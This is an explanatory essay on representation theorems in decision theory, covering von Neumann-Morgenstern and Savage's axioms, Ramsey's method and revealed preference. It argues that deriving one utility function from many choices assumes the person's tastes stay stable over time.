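# Representation theorems, revealed preference and the assumption of stable tastes

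## Preference, utility and the question of stable tastes

Economists and philosophers describe a person's choices in terms of preferences and utilities. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, or level with it. A utility is a number that marks an option's place in such a ranking. Representation theorems prove that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, ranks her options as if she were maximising a numerical quantity, usually the average utility of the possible outcomes. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices people actually made and tests whether a single utility function could account for all of them.

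Both methods derive one utility function from many choices, which makes sense only if the choices express the same tastes. When tastes change, the theorems remain true because their proofs don't depend on what people want. It is less clear what we can still learn from the theorems and tests about a person who wanted one thing in March and another in June.

### Preference relations

The basic object is a relation between pairs of options, written A ≽ B when a person regards A as at least as good as B. This "weak" preference defines the two everyday notions. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. The options may be holidays, jobs, bets or baskets of groceries, provided that she can have only one of them, but they need careful description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry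 points out that one person may prefer to drink coffee rather than tea, and a merchant may prefer to stock it, but nobody prefers coffee as such to tea as such.

Theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation. *Completeness* means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. *Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is a demanding condition. A person may lack a ranking only because she hasn't thought about the matter, and a little reflection would produce one. Sometimes, though, she could fill the gap in several ways and nothing yet settles which. Some gaps may be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry imagines someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A sensible person also doesn't always need a complete ranking.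 If she knows which of five things she likes best, she can take it and leave the other four unranked. Most decision theorists therefore require only that her preferences could be completed without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality, a condition the same entry traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

How strong an assumption completeness is also depends on what a preference is. Some economists take a preference to be only a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose. Completeness then holds automatically, because a person faced with two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may well choose without having reached any judgement.

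Transitivity has well-known counterexamples. In one, a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee is offered a thousand cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, and neither is her weak preference.

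The best-known defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any exchange she regards as an improvement. She walks into a shop holding A. The dealer sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She leaves with the stamp she brought, thirty cents poorer. Critics reply that preferences between stamps do not combine with preferences for money so mechanically. The argument also assumes that the collector's preferences stay the same while she trades. If she made the three exchanges on three different days, with a different transitive ranking each day, she would lose the same thirty cents, and the dealer's record of the trades would be the same.

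### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose someone is choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Give each city a number by counting the cities it is at least as good as, itself included. Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3. These numbers are a utility function *u* that represents her preferences, which means that for every pair of options

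u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B.

The counting method works for any finite set of options, so long as the ranking is complete and transitive. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is strictly better than A. B's count then includes everything in A's count plus B itself, so it is higher. Conversely, no assignment of numbers can match a ranking that lacks either property, because numbers are themselves completely and transitively ordered. This proves the simplest representation theorem, which is that for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive.

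Utility of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good utility function, so 0, 3 and 100 would do as well as 1, 2 and 3, and so would −7, −6 and 5,000. The large gap between 3 and 100 is therefore not evidence of a strong preference for Cardiff.

Ordinal utilities rank outcomes, but they are not enough to evaluate gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory compares a gamble that offers even odds of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 to one that offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale represents only the order of the four outcomes, so we can raise the 5 to 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3. To evaluate gambles we need *cardinal*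 utilities, where the sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The usual way to get them is to look at a person's preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes.

### Expected utility

Given such numbers, expected utility is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard vocabulary for it belongs to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of a book of 1954, distinguishes states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act attaches one consequence to each state. If the states are s₁ to sₙ, with probabilities P(s₁) to P(sₙ), and f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, then

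EU(f) = P(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ) · u(f(sₙ)).

Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl or into a saucer first. (Savage also lets him throw it away, which we can ignore.) The utilities in brackets are invented for illustration.

| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
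| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |

If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and breaking it into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8. The bowl's expected utility is slightly higher, so a cook who maximises expected utility will take the risk.

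### Two routes to a utility function

A representation theorem reverses the direction of the omelet calculation, which went from utilities and probabilities to a choice. It starts from a ranking of options that satisfies stated axioms and establishes that some numerical function of a stated form yields exactly that ranking. A second part, the uniqueness result, identifies which other functions would represent the ranking equally well. For the three holidays, any function that puts them in the same order would do. When the options include lotteries and the axioms are stronger, only the zero point and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The person need not calculate anything, but her preferences must rank every option in the theorem's domain, which usually includes a great many that nobody will ever offer her.

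Revealed preference theory requires far less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe its usual data as a record of the bundles of goods that a consumer bought in periods 1 to T, with the prices in each period. If she bought a basket for £30 when another would have cost her £25, her purchase reveals a strict preference for the first, since she could have bought the second and had money left over. A utility function U *rationalises* the record if, in every period, the bundle she bought has at least as much utility as any other bundle that cost no more. A function that gives every bundle the same utility rationalises any record, so the theory also assumes that more is better. Under that assumption, a record cannot be rationalised if it contains a certain kind of cycle, which the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids.

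One method starts from a full ranking and the other from a finite record. The record is a more realistic starting point but supports weaker conclusions, because a handful of purchases that pass the test will typically fit many utility functions that give different rankings of the bundles the consumer never faced.

The main ideas date from 1926 to 1954. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, says the essay sketches a way to measure degrees of belief, along with axioms for a "somewhat incomplete" representation theorem. Meanwhile, economists were coming to doubt that satisfaction could be measured. In the standard history of consumer theory, which Hands sets out, cardinal utility lasted from 1871 to about 1935, when the ordinal view replaced it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tried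 to do without the concept of utility. According to Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, economists generally agree that his programme succeeded in 1950, when Hendrik Houthakker proved revealed preference theory logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, though this equivalence seems at odds with Samuelson's original aim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already reintroduced cardinal utility in 1944, with a theorem about preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Savage's 1954 theory dropped the known probabilities and derived both beliefs and utilities from a ranking of acts.

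### Changes of information and changes of taste

Some changes of preference are compatible with stable tastes. Someone offered a choice between two lottery tickets will not care which she gets, but if she learns that the left-hand ticket has won, she will prefer that one. She wanted the prize all along, so this is a *derived* preference change, one that follows from new information about how to get what a person already wanted.

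A *fundamental* preference change is a change in what a person wants that does not merely follow from new information. Suppose a student who prefers philosophy to accountancy switches because she has always cared about money and hears that philosophers earn little. Her change is derived. It would be fundamental if she heard nothing of the kind and simply lost her taste for philosophy. Gaining a preference where she had none, or losing one without replacing it, can also be a fundamental change.

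News can cause a fundamental change in preference, which makes the distinction harder to draw than the lottery example suggests. Suppose that the student learns of her old teacher's death and finds that philosophy no longer interests her. The news has changed her preference, but it is not evidence that philosophy was a poor means to something else she wanted. The change is fundamental if the news just altered her, rather than giving her a reason to change in light of what she already wanted. Some economists have tried to explain away every apparent fundamental change.

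In the expected utility formula, a change in belief alters the probabilities, while a change in taste alters the utilities. Suppose the cook hears that the eggs are older than he thought, so the probability of a good one drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The bowl is now worth 8 and the saucer 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, so he switches to the saucer, although his utilities haven't changed. Suppose instead that the probability stays at 0.9 but he comes to mind washing up less, which raises the utilities of the two saucer outcomes from 9 and 7 to 9.5 and 7.5. The saucer is then worth 9.3 and the bowl 9, so he again switches to the saucer. An observer would see the same switch in both cases.

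### What has to stay the same

A single choice does not determine a utility function. If a traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok, we still don't know where she ranks Amsterdam. Ten destinations make forty-five pairs, and measuring the differences in utility between them also requires choices between gambles. She has to make these choices one after another, and anyone who combines them into one utility function assumes that her ranking stays the same throughout.

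Savage's theory has no place for a change in a person's preferences. It "makes no formal reference to time", he wrote, and acts and decisions are "timeless". The theory treats what we would ordinarily call a chain of decisions as a single act. For example, a cook decides once, at the start, to "break the egg into the bowl and, if that ruins the omelet, have toast". Savage thought it beyond human power to plan even a picnic in this way, and defended the idea for small, artificially limited problems. The cook can learn as much as he likes, because his plan already provides for what he might find out. But he decides only once, so he has no later choice in which he could want something else. An observer who hopes to infer his ranking from his choices, however, will need to see him choose many times.

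In the purchase records that Dziewulski and colleagues describe, every price and bundle is dated, but the same utility function applies to every period. A shopper's ranking of groceries must therefore stay constant over time, which is in one respect a stricter requirement than Savage's. Her ranking depends partly on what she believes about the groceries, so a newspaper report that some food is harmful can make her purchases inconsistent with a single utility function even though her fundamental preferences have not changed.

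The older "weak axiom" of revealed preference has the same feature. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a person who chooses x when y is available, and on another occasion chooses y when x is available, counts as inconsistent and irrational. That is a harsh conclusion about someone who may only have changed her mind. One of the main criticisms of applied work in the field that Blundell (2017) lists in *Consumer Behaviour & Revealed Preference* is that a failed test does not show what kind of irrationality is involved, or how far and in what direction tastes have changed. If it takes several choices to find one utility function, tastes must stay the same between them.

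## Deriving utility from choices among lotteries

The traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, but this ranking doesn't show how strong her preferences are. She may think Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ramsey, and after him von Neumann and Morgenstern, with a way to measure this. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the chances until she is indifferent. If a small chance of Cardiff is enough to make her indifferent, she thinks Bangkok little better than Amsterdam. If it takes a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

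That last step assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies this assumption. Its axioms concern only how she ranks lotteries and do not mention utility, but anyone who satisfies them ranks lotteries in order of their expected utility.

### The axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each of a finite number of outcomes, and the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome such as Bangkok counts as a lottery that yields Bangkok with probability 1. The theorem also needs mixtures. If p and q are lotteries and a is a number between 0 and 1, then ap + (1 − a)q is the lottery that gives p with probability a and q otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) mixes two lotteries over three outcomes, with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If a is 0.6, the first outcome has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and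 the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The theorem treats this two-stage lottery as the same as a single draw with the same probabilities. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, this assumes that the person cares only about which outcome she gets and that she can work out the combined probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates the first assumption, unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

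The first two axioms, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are the ones used for ranking holidays, but now they apply to lotteries. Completeness becomes more demanding, because even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries and she must be able to rank every pair. Anyone who cannot rank losing the pyramids against losing the giant panda violates it.

A car buyer violates transitivity if they prefer car B to car A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is more beautiful, even though each preference has a sensible reason.

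*Continuity* is the condition that if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

ap + (1 − a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1 − b)r.

Suppose someone prefers p to q and q to r. The continuity axiom requires them to prefer a gamble between p and r to q if the risk of r is small enough, however bad r is, and to prefer q to the gamble if the chance of p is small enough, however good p is. For example, let p be winning $10, q carrying on as before, and r death. Many people think that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, and the axiom rules out that preference. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. The second half of the axiom rules out the preferences of a believer who would stake a comfortable life on a chance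 of paradise no matter how small that chance was.

*Independence* is the condition that for any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability a above 0,

p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r.

Suppose someone must pick p or q before a coin is tossed. She gets her pick on heads and r on tails. If she prefers p to q, the axiom requires her to pick p, because she gets r on tails either way.

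People often break this axiom. The economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known example in the early 1950s, and the Stanford entry describes it using a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which wins.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

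Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they see no point in risking nothing at all when they could be sure of $2,400. They also prefer L3 to L4, where they may well end up with nothing anyway. But tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. Without those tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so independence forbids the combination. No utilities can account for it either. A preference for L2 over L1 requires

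0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0),

and a preference for L3 over L4 requires the reverse. Whether these people are irrational is a separate question, and the theorem doesn't depend on the answer.

### From the axioms to expected utility

The proof replaces every lottery with an equally good one whose only prizes are the best and worst outcomes. These lotteries are easy to rank because they differ only in the chance of the best outcome.

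The traveller has finitely many outcomes and ranks them completely and transitively, so there must be a best one and a worst one, here Cardiff and Amsterdam. By independence, no mixture of outcomes can be better than Cardiff or worse than Amsterdam. (If she were indifferent between those two, she would be indifferent between all lotteries, and we could give every outcome a utility of 0.)

She must also prefer a higher chance of Cardiff to a lower one. Dean derives this in *Risk and Uncertainty* by applying independence twice. Suppose the chances are 80 and 60 per cent, with Amsterdam as the other prize, and let M be the lottery with the 80 per cent chance. She prefers M to Amsterdam for certain, because M replaces Amsterdam with Cardiff in 80 per cent of cases. A second lottery gives M with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. She prefers M to this second lottery, which replaces M with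 something worse a quarter of the time. Three quarters of 80 per cent is 60 per cent, so the second lottery is the 60 per cent chance of Cardiff.

Next, we need to find a chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. As the chance rises from 0 to 1, the lottery keeps improving, from worse than Bangkok to better, so there is a single point c at which it stops being worse. If the lottery at c were worse than Bangkok, then by continuity we could mix in a little Cardiff and it would still be worse. But the mixture would have a chance of Cardiff above c, where the lottery is no longer worse. If the lottery at c were better than Bangkok, mixing in a little Amsterdam would lead to a similar contradiction. She must therefore be indifferent at c, and only there, since any other chance of Cardiff would make the lottery better or worse than Bangkok.

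We call each outcome's matching chance its utility. Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75. We add a fourth city, Dublin, with a matching chance of 0.25.

Independence extends these numbers from cities to lotteries. Consider a 60 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 40 per cent chance of Dublin. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, so we can put that gamble in Bangkok's place without making the whole lottery better or worse. We can likewise replace Dublin with a 0.25 chance of Cardiff. The only prizes left are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the overall chance of Cardiff is

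0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55.

This is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces to a chance of Cardiff in this way, and she prefers higher chances to lower ones, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. We can infer, for example, that she prefers this lottery to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, although nobody has asked her.

The converse is easier to prove. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, her ranking satisfies all four axioms. For independence, the difference in expected utility between ap + (1 − a)r and aq + (1 − a)r is a times the difference between p and q, so the two differences have the same sign.

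Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the theorem in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and in 2025 Li proved it in another such program, Lean 4. These programs guarantee that the conclusion follows from the axioms as entered, so the exact wording of the axioms matters. Li's continuity axiom applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, whereas the version on MIT OpenCourseWare requires p ≻ q ≻ r. Li's version therefore covers the case where q is p itself. In that case, some mixture of p with the worse lottery r would have to be better than p, which independence rules out. Taken literally, Li's axioms fit only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r solves the problem.

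### What the numbers mean

We chose 1 and 0 for Cardiff and Amsterdam, but any other two numbers would have done, provided that Cardiff's was higher. Suppose v is another utility function whose expected values give the same ranking of lotteries. Then v must assign Bangkok the same value as the gamble that matches it:

v(Bangkok) = 0.75 · v(Cardiff) + 0.25 · v(Amsterdam).

Once we have chosen v's values for the best and worst outcomes, the matching chances determine all the others. This gives the uniqueness result that u and v represent the same ranking of lotteries exactly when v = ku + m for some numbers k > 0 and m. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for instance, Bangkok has to be at 4.

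Ratios of utility differences are the same on every such scale, so they reflect the traveller's preferences. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales, at 0.75 against 0.25 on the first and 3 against 1 on the second. Ratios of the utilities themselves are meaningless because they change with the scale. Cardiff has five times Amsterdam's utility on the second scale, but on the first the ratio is undefined because Amsterdam's utility is zero.

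We can't take the square root of every number here, although doing so would be harmless on an ordinal scale. It would raise Bangkok from 0.75 to about 0.87, and she would then appear to prefer Bangkok to a gamble she finds equally good.

The numbers also do not measure how good an outcome is in absolute terms. Suppose two people both rank the cities as the traveller does and both give Bangkok a matching chance of 3/4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one of them might love Cardiff while the other thinks it only the least bad option. Their utilities would be the same, so we could not tell from them who would gain more from the trip.

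With three outcomes, one matching chance determines the ranking of infinitely many lotteries. MIT OpenCourseWare draws these lotteries as points in a triangle, with the chance of the middle outcome on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical. Independence makes the lines that connect equally good lotteries straight and parallel. For our traveller, each line has a slope of −0.75, because she values any added chance of Bangkok as much as 0.75 times that added chance of Cardiff. If her matching chance rose to 0.9, all the lines would become steeper, so relying on her old answer could lead to many wrong inferences about her choices.

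### The standard gamble

Measuring utility by matching chances is known as the *standard gamble*. Health researchers use it to value states of illness, often with full health as the best outcome. Most people cannot name their matching chance immediately, so an interviewer can offer a series of choices. The first might be between Bangkok for certain and an even chance of the best outcome. The interviewer then lowers the chance to 25 per cent if the traveller takes the gamble, or raises it to 75 per cent if the traveller declines. Each answer halves the range in which the matching chance must lie, and seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point. The interviewer needs a new series of choices for each further outcome.

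The theorem describes a ranking that is already complete, but the interviewer has to collect it piece by piece. Suppose someone's best outcome is a day at the seaside and her worst is a day of housework, and we set their utilities at 1 and 0. A hike and a film fall in between, and their utilities for her on two successive days are as follows.

| | Hike | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | 0.5 |
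| Tuesday | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An interviewer accurately measures the person's utility for the hike on Monday and for the film on Tuesday. She writes down 0.6 for the hike and 0.7 for the film, and concludes that the person prefers the film. But the person preferred the hike on both days, so the interviewer's utility function gives a ranking the person never had. If the interviewer had measured the film on Monday and the hike on Tuesday, she would have written down 0.5 for the film and 0.8 for the hike. The order would have been right, but the gap would have been 0.3, three times what it was on either day.

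Nothing here conflicts with the theorem. If the person's preferences satisfy the axioms on Monday, the theorem gives her a utility function for Monday. If they also satisfy the axioms on Tuesday, it gives her one for Tuesday. No axiom relates the two rankings to each other, so they could differ far more than they do in this example. The assumption that tastes stay the same belongs to the interviewer, who makes it when she puts Monday's 0.6 and Tuesday's 0.7 on the same scale. (The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't show that the person has come to enjoy hiking more, either, since comparing utilities held at different times takes further assumptions.)

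### Changes that look like mistakes

The interviewer may not notice that anything has gone wrong, because a single matching chance for each outcome will always fit some utility function. But suppose she also asks the person to choose directly between the hike and the film, and they pick the hike. According to her notes, the person prefers the hike to the film, is indifferent between the film and a 0.7 chance of the seaside, prefers that chance to a 0.6 chance, and is indifferent between the 0.6 chance and the hike. This cycle looks like a failure of transitivity, although the person's ranking was transitive on both days.

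A change of taste can also look like a failure of independence. In Allais's example, let $0 have a utility of 0 and $2,500 a utility of 1. The choice in each pair then depends on whether the utility of $2,400 is above or below 33/34 (about 0.971). Someone for whom it is 0.98 on Monday and 0.96 on Tuesday will choose L2 over L1 on Monday and L3 over L4 on Tuesday, while satisfying independence on both days. Changing tastes don't explain Allais's result, because many people hold both preferences at the same time. But observing the two choices on different days isn't enough to show that the person has violated independence.

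Independence connects a person's present ranking of p and q with his present ranking of the two mixtures, so he can satisfy it even if his tastes change over time. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that we can regard it as an axiom of "dynamic consistency", because a person who satisfies it would not change his mind after the coin toss. But that follows only if he still ranks p and q the same way after the toss. If his tastes change while he waits for the coin to land, he can satisfy independence both before and after the toss and still want to switch.

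An interviewer can reduce these risks by asking all her questions in one sitting and repeating some of them at the end, but people's answers vary even then. *Experience and rationality under risk* reports an experiment that elicited utilities through series of choices and gave each subject one earlier choice a second time. The repeated choice came from the last steps of the series, where the subject was close to indifferent. Subjects chose as they had before in 70.8 per cent of cases, and the reversals showed no systematic direction. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such studies. People who are nearly indifferent may choose either option without any change in taste, so a single reversal is weak evidence that someone's utilities have changed.

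Averages over longer periods can conceal changes in individuals' attitudes to risk. If £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, then someone who will give up a certain £50 only for at least a 70 per cent chance of £100, with nothing otherwise, gives £50 a utility of 0.7. If she becomes more cautious, that number rises. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports a study that elicited the risk and time preferences of 2,266 people daily during 2020. Their aversion to risk varied with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospitalisations, although average risk aversion appeared stable between waves of the survey. The hospital figures may have changed what people expected to need money for, rather than what they fundamentally wanted, but in either case utilities measured on different days would have been inconsistent.

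*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a study of how people in Lebanon value states of health, used the standard gamble. The researchers interviewed 21 of the respondents again three to four weeks after the first interview. The average valuation differed by only 0.0092 on a scale where full health is 1, but individual answers agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.667. All 21 people ranked the same state of health highest both times, but six of them reversed the order of the two worst states. If an interviewer had set the scale's zero at whichever state each person ranked last, those six people's scales would have had a different zero in each interview, unlike in the hike example, where the seaside and the housework stayed at the top and bottom on both days.

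## Deriving beliefs and tastes together from choices under uncertainty

The standard gamble works because the interviewer can state the chances, but most decisions don't come with stated chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. Her choice depends on the probability she assigns to a storm and on her utilities. If she stays in camp, an observer who knows neither can't tell whether she expects a storm or doesn't care much about the summit.

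Ramsey and Savage each proposed a way to work out a person's beliefs and tastes from a rich enough set of choices. Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to measure beliefs, while Savage started with beliefs. Both had to assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever state of the world occurs.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's first step is to find a proposition that the person thinks as likely to be true as false, and whose truth makes no difference to her in itself. He called propositions of the latter kind *ethically neutral*. For the traveller, it might be the proposition that a certain coin will land heads. We offer her two bets. One yields Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and the other yields Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails. If she is indifferent between the bets, and b is her degree of belief in heads, then

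b · u(Cardiff) + (1 − b) · u(Amsterdam) = b · u(Amsterdam) + (1 − b) · u(Cardiff).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show that this equation holds only if b is 1/2, because she does not value the two cities equally. The derivation needs ethical neutrality because, if she were superstitious and took heads as a good omen, Cardiff with heads would be worth more to her than Cardiff with tails, and we could not write u(Cardiff) on both sides.

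The coin now replaces the stated chances used in the standard gamble. We assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If the traveller finds Edinburgh as good as a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, Edinburgh has a utility of 0.5. If she finds Bangkok as good as a coin toss between Edinburgh and Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. We can measure the utility of any outcome as finely as we like by repeatedly halving the gaps.

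With the utilities in hand, we can measure her belief in other propositions. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a bet that yields Cardiff if the mayor wins re-election and Amsterdam if not. Her degree of belief that the mayor will win is then

(u(Bangkok) − u(Amsterdam)) / (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)) = 0.75.

Bets that depend on two propositions at once reveal how strongly she would believe one given the other. Ramsey argued that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. For instance, her degrees of belief that the mayor will win and that he won't must add up to 1.

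The method requires strong assumptions about the person's preferences. According to Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980, Ramsey's axioms require infinitely many outcomes with arbitrarily fine gradations of utility. They also require that we get the same measurement of her belief about the mayor whichever three cities we use, and Ramsey did not explain how to state this as a condition on preferences. In Fishburn's view, the mathematician Johann Pfanzagl came close to completing the theory in the 1960s, though without using ethically neutral propositions. Elliott also proves a Ramsey-style theorem without them.

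Because Ramsey's method uses utilities to measure beliefs, an observer can mistake a change of taste for a belief. Suppose he measures the traveller's utilities on Monday and uses them on Tuesday to measure her belief that the mayor will win. Overnight, her utility for Bangkok falls from 0.75 to 0.5. On Tuesday she is indifferent between Bangkok and the bet on the mayor, so her degree of belief is 0.5. The observer, still using Monday's figure, records 0.75 and so overstates her confidence that the mayor will win.

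### Savage's seven postulates

Savage's theory concerns a ranking of acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The ranking must cover every possible assignment. Fishburn considers the theory the first complete one of its kind and still one of the best. It rests on seven postulates, which Savage numbered P1 to P7.

P1 is the familiar condition that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.

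P2 is the *sure-thing principle*. Consider four acts whose outcomes depend on tomorrow's weather.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | museum ticket | £10 |
| Act 2 | cinema ticket | £10 |
| Act 3 | museum ticket | nothing |
| Act 4 | cinema ticket | nothing |

Acts 1 and 2 yield the same thing if it stays dry, so a preference between them can depend only on what they yield if it rains. Acts 3 and 4 differ in the same way. So the principle requires anyone who prefers act 1 to act 2 to prefer act 3 to act 4. It corresponds to the independence axiom for lotteries, and Allais's pair of preferences violates both for the same reason.

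The principle lets us speak of what someone prefers *given* an event. A person who prefers act 1 to act 2 prefers the museum to the cinema given rain, and we needn't mention the dry states because they can't affect this preference. It also follows that if she prefers one act to another both given rain and given dry weather, she must prefer it before she knows what the weather will be.

This reasoning goes wrong when a person's acts influence the states. Suppose a smoker assigns the following utilities.

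| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 4 |
| Quit | 9 | 3 |

If a woman prefers smoking whether her life will be long or short, the sure-thing principle implies that she should smoke, however much smoking is likely to shorten her life. Savage's theory avoids this result by requiring states that her acts can't affect. Instead of the length of her life, the states might describe how her body would respond to smoking. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an observer must then know which states she regards as independent of her acts before applying the theory. That is information about her beliefs, which the observer was supposed to derive from her choices.

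P3 requires a person to rank outcomes the same way given any event, except events she is certain won't happen. Someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa must prefer it whether the weekend is hot or cold, but few people's tastes in drinks are like that. To satisfy P3, we have to describe outcomes in more detail, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are separate outcomes.

P4 concerns bets. Suppose someone would rather win £10 if a coin lands heads than win £10 if it rains. This suggests that she thinks heads more likely than rain. P4 requires her to choose the coin again when the prize is £1,000 or a bicycle, because the size or kind of prize doesn't alter the chances. If the prize were an umbrella, she might prefer to win it if it rains, when she could use it, even though she thinks heads more likely. This would violate P4, but she could still satisfy P3 if she would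 rather have an umbrella than nothing in any weather. P3 requires only that the order of outcomes be the same in every state, while P4 also excludes prizes like the umbrella, whose value rises more than that of other prizes in some states.

In Savage's definition, a person considers one event more likely than another if she would rather bet on it for the same prize. The definition can't apply to somebody who is indifferent to every outcome, since he has no reason to prefer one bet to another, whatever he believes. Savage's postulate P5 excludes this case by requiring that a person strictly prefer at least one act to another.

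The first five postulates produce a ranking of events by likelihood. Savage added P6 to turn the ranking into numbers. Under P6, if a person prefers f to g, we can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing what f or g yields in any one of them would not change the preference, however good or bad the new outcome. The division is easier to imagine if the states include the results of repeated coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the person is indifferent between bets on any two of them. If she would rather bet on rain than on 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is about 0.3. More tosses would make the figure more precise.

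Once the events have probabilities, we can treat acts as lotteries. If the probability of rain is 0.3, an act that yields Cardiff if it rains and Amsterdam otherwise is a lottery with a 0.3 chance of Cardiff and a 0.7 chance of Amsterdam. Savage proved that a person who satisfies P1 to P6 ranks these lotteries in accordance with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem supplies the utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It requires that if f is better than every outcome g could lead to, f is at least as good as g. Fishburn later proved that P7 also puts upper and lower limits on utility, which Savage did not know when he wrote his book.

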